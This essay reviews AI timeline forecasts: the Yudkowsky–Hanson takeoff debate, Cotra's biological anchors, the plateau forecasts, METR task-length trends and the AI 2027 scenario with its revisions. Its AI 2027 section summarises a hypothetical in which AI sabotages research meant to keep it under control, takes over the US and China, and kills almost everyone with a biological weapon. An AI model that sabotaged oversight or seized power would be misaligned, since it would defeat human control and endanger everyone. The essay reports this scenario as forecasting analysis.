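A later reader, commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared this to astrology, the skill of writing things that people will later take for correct predictions. The comparison is a bit harsh on two people who were mostly trying to explain mechanisms, not compile forecasts, but it does suggest giving little weight to a final score of about three to two. The grader found it painful to search 700 pages for clear predictions, and recommended ignoring anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

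### What Yudkowsky conceded

By 2021 Yudkowsky had said he could imagine developers scaling up an AI to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary. He called the growth of ability without it one of the strange surprises that the future brings. He also found it more plausible than before that AI might stay impressive but not overwhelming for a while.

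He did not count this as a point for Hanson. He thought general abilities had turned out to need even less elaborate design than he had argued, and to grow quickly with more computing power, so reality was further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He had some support from the original debate, where he had called self-improvement the biggest reason to expect a sudden rise but "nowhere near" the only one, and had listed others, such as a jump in ability like the one between apes and humans.

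This defence supports some of his conclusions better than others. If general ability is easier to build than Hanson thought, that is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. But needing less ingenuity and far more hardware makes a small secret team less likely to build it first, and the dispute centred on such a team.

### Which conclusions depended on the route

The predicted timescale of weeks or hours was the part of the forecast that depended most on self-rewriting. It assumed that a program could make each improvement by itself, on the computer it already had. If improvement requires more chips, someone has to manufacture, install and power them, and a program must buy or steal computing time to grow. Progress can still be fast without self-rewriting. Programs that play Go went from never having beaten a professional to far above any human in about two years, and none of them rewrote its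 own code. If AI doesn't improve by rewriting itself, there is good reason to doubt a takeoff within hours, but much less reason to doubt one over a few years.

The expectation of a single winner depended on rivals being unable to copy the leader's improvements. A leader's discoveries spread because developers use similar designs, researchers publish their methods and staff change employers. Large training runs still favour concentration because few organisations can pay for them. The result is a handful of leaders, fewer than Hanson's broad economy suggests but more than the single program Yudkowsky expected.

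The expectation of little warning rested on the assumption that AI would be built in a basement. A team with a desktop computer can work unseen, but a company that builds huge data centres and sells access to its models cannot hide that it is making progress. The next model's abilities may still surprise outsiders. Even its developers may not know what it can do until they test it, because they do not write its abilities in one at a time.

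The conclusion that AI would become very powerful rested on general reasons that did not involve self-rewriting, for example that nothing makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence, and that people can copy software and run it on faster machines. Hanson accepted this conclusion too. "Future superintelligences will exist," he wrote in 2011, in the same post in which he argued against the basement scenario. The rise of capable AI therefore supports both men's views over the view that machines would never get far, but it does little to settle their disagreement. Anyone who stopped expecting powerful AI in 2015 because no program was rewriting itself was mistaken, since the general reasons still held.

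Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues have since said that self-improvement was mainly an argument for this broader conclusion. Many people in the 2000s doubted that AI could ever go far beyond human ability, and describing one mechanism that would take it there was enough to answer them. The argument still serves that purpose, because a route can show that an outcome is possible even if the outcome comes about another way. But self-improvement was also a forecast and a plan. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI, and in 2011 Yudkowsky told his audience that he and his colleagues tended to picture a team in a basement.

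His practical worry was about the goals such an AI would have. Hanson noted in 2008 that the values of a single AI matter most if it will dominate all the others, and he listed shared standards and leaking information among the things that make such dominance less likely. Both turned out to be common in AI. They lower the chance that everything depends on one program's goals, but developers who copy one another's methods may also copy the same mistakes into all their systems.

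## AI forecasts tied to computing power

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for years about how powerful AI would arrive, but neither gave a date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a model to forecast a median date of about 2053, assuming that developers would build powerful AI by training neural networks with more and more computing power. Developers did take that route, but much faster than the model allowed for.

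### From brains to a date

The model, called *biological anchors*, has three steps, which Scott Alexander sets out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). First, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI about as capable as a person. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew the figure for a human-level AI, so Cotra made several guesses from biology (the anchors) and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing capacity of one human brain. These differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, because learning longer tasks takes more computation. Another anchor added up the computation in the brains of all the animals that have ever lived.

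Second, Cotra forecast how much *effective* computing power developers would have each year. This is the physical amount, which depends on budgets and prices, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective computing power, even if the physical amount stays the same.

The third step finds the year in which the available amount reaches the required amount:

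years to wait = log(amount needed ÷ amount available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Alexander estimates that effective computing power must grow by about twelve powers of ten. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, that takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes just under 12. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model and does not reproduce its date, but it shows how much each input matters. A requirement ten times larger delays the date by less than two years even at the slower growth rate, whereas switching between the two growth rates moves it by about ten years.

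### The growth rate that was wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's version with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's original model.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
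|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computing power | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is calculated from the other two expected figures, and the 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices well, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but they left out that developers would also run their training for longer. Faster-than-expected growth in algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the total gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. Compounded over five years, the expected rate multiplies effective computing power by about 600, and the measured rate by about 140,000.

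Cotra based the estimate for algorithms mainly on a single 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition but not at a human-level AI, because nobody had built one to measure against. The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The adjustment explains only part of the error, since the unadjusted figure would have raised total growth to just 4.7-fold.

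The larger problem was the choice of image recognition as the test, because by 2020 it was an easy task with few improvements left to find. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which new methods saved more computing power as models got larger. A study of small image networks would therefore understate the savings in frontier models.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a roughly 3-fold to 4-fold efficiency gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about 6-fold a year, but its figures for individual model families range from no improvement to 50-fold.

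| Version of the model | Effective computing power, growth per year | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 3.6-fold | about 2053 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 3.6-fold | 2043 |
| Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measurements (Crox, 2025) | 10.7-fold | 2030 |

The last row corrects Davidson's version, and nobody seems to have published the same correction for Cotra's original. Cotra had moved to a personal median of 2040 by 2022. None of these dates can be scored yet, but an input to the forecast has clearly turned out wrong. Alexander calls 2053 about twenty years too late because informed forecasts now mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

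### What the critics got right

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computing gets cheaper forever, any target eventually becomes affordable. This objection has mattered little because AI advanced too quickly to depend on decades of further price falls. The model's weak point turned out to be its forecast for algorithms. Almost in passing, nostalgebraist had also pointed out that this forecast rested on one paper and that Cotra admitted having spent the least time on it.

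Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, also noticed this weakness. Cotra's model used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges that could change over time. As a result, it was too confident and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. With two more years of data, Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had.

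Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. He saw no reason to think that the computation in brains or worms had anything to do with what an AI would need. He also expected some change in how AI is built to make the calculation irrelevant, much as engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but could not have built one in 1900 with any amount of extra effort.

He added an argument that holds even for someone who accepts the model. If neural networks would not produce powerful AI until the 2050s, many clever people will spend the intervening decades looking for a better method, and will probably find one. The outcome arrives by whichever route is quickest, so its median date can be no later than the median date for any one route. This applies to dates the rule that a route cannot be more likely than the outcome. Suppose that neural networks have a 50% chance of producing human-level AI by 2053,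 and that other methods have a 30% chance by the same year. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%.

Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than Cotra's date, although nothing has replaced neural networks and the original route turned out to be faster. His argument is a reason to move any forecast based on one route to an earlier date, but it provides no way to work out how much earlier.

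### Does the method deserve credit?

Alexander defended Cotra's forecast in 2026. Cotra had assumed that AI would improve mostly through increases in effective computing power, and that this improvement would be smooth enough to measure, when many people found both ideas strange. Alexander argued that correcting one number, or at most two, gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. He also objected to people who concluded that an imperfect forecast could be ignored, because the forecast could be wrong in either direction, and in this case less time was left than it suggested.

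Critics answered that forecasts should be judged by their accuracy, and that Yudkowsky's reply, an imaginary dialogue with no equations, was more accurate than this one. They especially criticised the anchors. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a reasonable attempt at the right answer, but a sensible average of absurd estimates is no reason to trust the forecaster. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the result. He allows that this may have been luck.

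The critics and Alexander also disagree about whether the change Yudkowsky expected has happened. In 2024 developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The critics saw this as the sort of new method that throws off a calculation based on the size of training runs. Alexander saw it as a change in the trend too small to matter over twelve powers of ten.

Hobbhahn corrected the model within about two years of its publication, well before forecasters had settled on today's earlier dates, so the case for giving it credit is stronger than if the repair had come after the answer was known. Cotra had divided the forecast into parts, which made it possible for other people to find the bad one. A forecast of only "2053" would have given them nothing to check. Spelling out a route has this advantage, although it didn't help people who read only the date.

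### When larger training runs seemed to stop paying

Cotra underestimated how much progress the route would bring, and others expected that progress to stop. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, recall that many researchers thought progress was levelling off before the first reasoning models appeared in the autumn of 2024. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining ever larger models on ever more text had become extremely expensive, and the gains seemed to be shrinking.

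Figures that OpenAI kept private at the time suggest that these researchers were right about pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in November 2026 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They give each model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A score of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40% on average (as a geometric mean). The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

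The models nevertheless improved a great deal during those three years. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. Developers make such models by adding a second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model works through problems step by step and is rewarded for correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, has a capability score of 127, while the reasoning model o3 has 149.

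METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the same improvement by giving models software tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which each model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports lengths of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

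Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks four measures of ability and finds that progress sped up on three. The best description of progress on those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. All three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The jump may therefore have been smaller in work where answers are hard to check.

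People who expected AI progress to stall because pretraining was stalling were right about pretraining but wrong about AI progress. Those who extended the trend came closer. Ho and colleagues combined 38 tests into one scale and checked how well a straight line drawn at the start of September 2024 would have predicted the following year. They chose the least favourable date, just before the first reasoning model. The line came out only slightly too low, even though someone drawing it would not have known that reasoning models were coming. Over the whole period, they found that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.95 from about April 2024. That date is rough, because it falls five months before o1-preview and the same procedure wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on artificial data that had none.

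### The plateau forecast of February 2026

Ge and colleagues then asked whether progress along the new route would level off too. METR had found that the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, which is exponential growth. Ge and colleagues argued that the same data fit an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply until a turning point and then flattens. When they fitted one such curve to the 15 leading models, the turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their analysis.

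Their fuller model treats ability as a product of two parts:

task length = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Ge and colleagues also multiply each part by a constant, and set reasoning ability to zero for models that do not reason. Each part follows its own S-curve. Because the parts are multiplied together, one can keep the total rising steeply while the other flattens, and a series of such curves can look like a single exponential for years. They prove that if no further part is added, the total levels off soon after the last one does. In their fit, base ability passed its turning point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then flattens while METR's keeps rising steeply.

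They presented this as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and said continued exponential growth was plausible too. They expect a plateau only if no new breakthrough comes along. The two-part curve fits the data more closely than METR's, but it has more adjustable numbers, and they tested it on the same 15 models they used to fit it. They also measured errors in task length itself, while METR used its logarithm. Their choice gives the newest models, with the longest tasks, much more influence on the result.

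### How the forecast did in 2026

The single curve's forecast failed quickly. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. GPT-5's time horizon was about three hours two months after the supposed turning point, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be much above six. Claude Opus 4.6, released by the AI company Anthropic in the same month as the paper, reached 12 hours. Lee warns that METR's range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so this result alone did not rule out a ceiling of six. Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the best result later that spring was 16 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, which means doubling in under four months.

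The two-part model is harder to test, because its forecast doesn't diverge from METR's until July 2026. But its account of the base models was soon out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's researchers, who now include Cotra, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. So Ge and colleagues were right that OpenAI's base models had flattened, but the flat stretch ended the month they published.

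Lower loss seems to have brought new abilities. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Zvi accepts this account but notes that everything about the models was improving at the same time, so the fall in loss may not be the cause. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in December, and it also falls over time.

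Broader measures do not show a plateau either. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a report that METR produced in November 2026 with unusual access to Anthropic. METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of this. nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous critic of Cotra's model, suggests a more ordinary cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this reading, each company got one boost from reasoning, at different times, and neither should expect a second from the same source.

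The best evidence for something like a plateau comes from ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than one would expect from METR's tests. Marcus objects that METR's headline figure covers only software and requires only 50% success. Both points are good reasons to distrust the steepest forecasts. But in Naam's figures task length still grew during the months when the plateau should have begun to show.

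Ge and colleagues could reasonably answer that whatever lowered OpenAI's loss in 2026 was the breakthrough their forecast allowed for. Their forecast specified a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning but gave no way of measuring that in advance, so the dispute would be much like the one over what Yudkowsky meant by an "insight".

### Why did the loss fall?

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered a simple version of this explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of stored-up discoveries at once. The loss fell from about 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly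 0.06 a year. If gw is right, both the flat stretch and the steep one depart from a steadier trend near that average, and the steep one should soon end.

The curve's shape may also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord fears. OpenAI uses a small set of its own code as the test, and Zvi mentions that the company changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in the years when the curve was flat. Zvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

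These explanations lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says nobody knows what they will be. Starting from 0.76, a fall to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate, a little over a year at the average rate and about three years at the old one. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, as it has in mathematics. If that happens, loss would fall even faster than the recent rate.

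### How long until the next new method?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander questions whether powerful AI must be far off if it requires something new. Many sceptics draw that conclusion because, while they accept that AI has improved, they think language models can never match people in general ability. Alexander accepts their premise for the sake of argument. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. If the wait for the next advance of that size is as long as the time since then, it should come in about nine years, and there is a 25% chance that it will come within three.

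These figures come from a rule often called Lindy's law, under which a wait that has lasted T years has a t/(t + T) chance of ending within another t years. Suppose the whole wait between two advances lasts D years, and we observe it at a random moment, T years in. It ends within t more years if D is at most T + t, or equivalently if the fraction already past, T/D, is at least T/(T + t). A random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait, so the chance is 1 − T/(T + t), which equals t/(t + T). With T = 9 and t = 3, the chance is 3/12.

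The answer depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. Alexander works out the middle two rows below, and the others apply the same rule to other dates on his list of landmarks:

| Last advance of the necessary size | Years since (T) | Chance of another within 3 years | Wait for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 8 months |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 3 years |
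| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | about 5 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 5% | about 20 years |

A sceptic who thinks AI took a wrong turn in 1967 can therefore use the rule and still be fairly relaxed. Alexander thinks such a wrong turn is unlikely, because the brain is a neural network and even prominent critics such as Yann LeCun mostly object to language models rather than to deep learning.

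The list of landmarks provides almost no evidence for checking the rule's 25% forecast. The fairer test is to look at earlier waits that had also reached nine years, and there is only one. It began in 1967, reached nine years in 1976 and then lasted another 34. The three waits that began in 2010 or later ended after seven, five and two years. Counting how often a 25% forecast would have come true doesn't test the rule, because the last quarter of any completed wait always contains a quarter of its years. The rule would pass whatever the dates were.

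The rule is meant for someone who knows only how long the current wait has lasted. It also follows if advances come at a steady rate and one initially treats all rates as equally likely. But the list offers some evidence about the rate. Four advances in the 59 years since 1967 would imply about an 18% chance of another within three years, while three in the 16 years since 2010 would imply about 43%. Some of the recent advances were smaller than the transformer, so 43% is probably too high for one of that size. Alexander's 25% lies between the two figures and is a reasonable rough guess.

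Alexander expects the next discovery to come sooner than the rule implies. It may be harder because researchers have already made the easy ones, but he argues that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which roughly cancels this out. He adds that AI has grown unusually fast and will soon have AI systems among its researchers.

A discovery also takes time to put to use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went on building up computing power, which companies now have and could apply to a new method at once. But if it still took two years, the method would have to appear within one year to be in use within three, and the rule gives that only a 10% chance. A new method might also not lead to human-level AI, and someone who gives it an even chance of doing so should halve the 25% as well.

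Alexander's last argument, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that companies have little reason to risk new methods while the current one keeps improving with more computing power. If that stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying ideas that already exist and then resume progress. This is close to what happened in 2024, when reasoning models took over from pretraining with hardly a pause. But that is one example, from a period when the field was rapidly gaining money and researchers. After 1967, finding a way forward took 43 years, though far fewer people were looking and their computers were much weaker.

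## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Scott Alexander also helped to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast that spells out far more of the route than Cotra's did. The forecast is a story that begins in mid-2025, in which powerful AI arrives because AI systems take over AI research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and Eli Lifland, a co-author, have since moved their dates later and then earlier again, and have usually said why.

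### From coding to superintelligence

In AI 2027, AI systems improve mostly at programming through 2025 and 2026. By early 2026, they make a leading company's progress on AI software 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027, they can do nearly all the programming, and China steals the company's best model. Over the rest of that year, the AI systems take over the other parts of research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Getting from automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, takes about a year. Yudkowsky described this loop in 2008, but here it happens inside a large company, with rivals and a government involved, rather than in a basement.

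Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down while China is only months behind. In one ending, the company races on, AI systems end up running both the United States and China, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and stays in control, but it needs a good deal of luck. Lifland says the team tried to write a version that needed less luck and could not make it realistic.

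### The story and the odds

Nobody on the team expected events to follow the scenario. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He recalled estimating a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% that the AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story.

He also pointed out that although each added detail makes a story less probable, leaving out every surprise makes it improbable too. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, the most likely outcome in any one month is that it doesn't happen. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will therefore describe five quiet years, although the chance of at least one such event in that time is 84%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

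The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing in 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but shifting everything in the story by a year would have been a lot of work. The team still considered 2027 about the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. For example, if a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the other 48% over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls near the end of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

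### How the dates moved

The main milestone that AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that beats a leading company's best programmers. Its authors' December 2025 model replaced this with an *automated coder*, which exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The new milestone is slightly easier to reach, so a forecaster whose views hadn't changed should give it a slightly earlier date.

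*Top-expert AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2028 | 2031 |
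| July–August 2025 | Top-expert AI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-expert AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
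| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, explains why their timelines lengthened in 2025. In July Lifland corrected errors in the original model and took account of a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved his forecast to 2035 because of early results from a new model, so this was mostly a change of method. Kokotajlo's changes were more a response to events. In November he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

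In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this to mean that human-level AI was not coming in 2027. But a median of 2030 leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date. In January several newspapers made a related mistake by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

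In April the authors changed direction and forecast faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new results from METR, including those for Claude Opus 4.6. The length of tasks AI could complete had been growing faster than the authors had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

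Kokotajlo moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier, partly because he lowered the target for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or about six months at four months per doubling. On this rough calculation, the lower target accounts for a third of the shift, and the faster trend for most of the rest.

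The dates hardly moved in August. The largest revision came three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's finding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave top-expert AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks many people were reacting late to things they should already have known.

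Lifland's dates show how hard it is to correct for a model's flaws. In 2025 his model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. By November he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, before either of those dates.

### What came true

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. In February it put the overall pace at about 65%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

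The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded in February concerned computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75%, but the authors preferred to average within categories first, which gave at most 66%. They dropped some old predictions in August, so the rise since February reflects both faster progress and a changed set of predictions.

| In the scenario | In reality, by August 2026 |
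|---|---|
| AI automates much of programming in early 2026 | Largely right |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months, on one combined scale |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months, as of February |
| That company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Probably not |
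| Revenue of the leading AI company | 80% of the prediction in February, later above it |
| Speed-up of programmers and researchers by AI | Well behind |
| Public attention to AI, in one survey | No increase, the authors' largest error |

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that in the February grading the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The 65% came mostly from measures like test scores and data-centre construction. This matters because the speed-up drives the rest of the story. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but it is less direct evidence about research. The 17% figure was low partly because the authors had reduced their own estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story.

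The Chinese consolidation described in the scenario did not happen. This matters more for the scenario's endings than for its date, because American companies can automate programming without a strong Chinese programme close behind them. In the story, that programme makes slowing down very hard. However, American companies are racing one another more closely than in the story, which could produce similar pressure.

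### Can "on track but slower" be wrong?

Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are following it, he adjusts the speed. In the story, coding is automated at about the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication, so the adjusted date is

2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ pace

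An automated coder would arrive in the summer of 2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, in October 2028 at 50%, and in the spring of 2032 at 25%. Since the graders work out the pace afterwards, they could describe almost any progress as on track. The forecast needs a minimum pace. If the forecasters said now that anything below 50% would count as off track, the forecast would fail unless an automated coder appeared by October 2028.

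If events were following the scenario at a single, slower pace, the different measures should lag by similar amounts. In February, one measure was at 17% of its predicted value and another was at 80%. That looked more like a different scenario, in which AI sells well before it helps much with research. METR's November findings weaken that interpretation, but it was reasonable at the time.

A third test is whether events happen in the predicted order. The forecast would be wrong about the middle of the route if companies automated programming but their research did not speed up, however fast the earlier steps had gone. The same would be true if AI could do most other office work but still needed human programmers.

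The scenario has been on track so far, but this is also weak evidence for its most dramatic part, the takeoff. AI 2027 mainly continues existing trends until the end of 2026, and differs only after that from a scenario in which progress stays steady for another twenty years. In February the authors wrote that it would probably be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

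Since August the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, a late arrival will not count against the forecasts. That is fair, but someone will have to judge whether a slowdown was large enough to explain the delay, and the commission's forecast of terrorism has the same difficulty.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

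The AI Futures Model, which the group introduced in December 2025, estimates how much effective computing power an automated coder needs and when a company will have it. Cotra's model used the same quantity but based the requirement on brains, while this one bases it on recent AI systems. The group first set the requirement by extending METR's measurements of task length, but was unhappy with this because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

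In August the authors added two other indicators. One is how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them U times as fast, the simple version of the method assumes that U − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) ÷ (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of about May 2028. The inputs are very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, and the authors derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from its surveys. With those figures, the wait is only about nine months. If the present speed-up is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is almost four years, even with a five-month doubling time.

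The surveys are weak evidence because they used different averages and probably sampled different kinds of people. The earlier one reported a median of 1.25 among especially heavy users of Claude Code, and the later one reported a geometric mean of 4. METR (2026) considers the figure of 1.04 unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part in the experiment if it meant working without AI.

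A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that a programmer who works 20 times as fast with AI is still doing something the AI can't do alone. A very large speed-up suggests that little human work is left, but it doesn't indicate how long that work will take to automate.

The other new indicator is revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a combined scale of AI ability, and the authors extrapolate from this to the revenue they expect once an automated coder exists. Another reader of the AI Futures Project blog trusted this indicator least, because much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Competition could also hold revenue down while ability rises.

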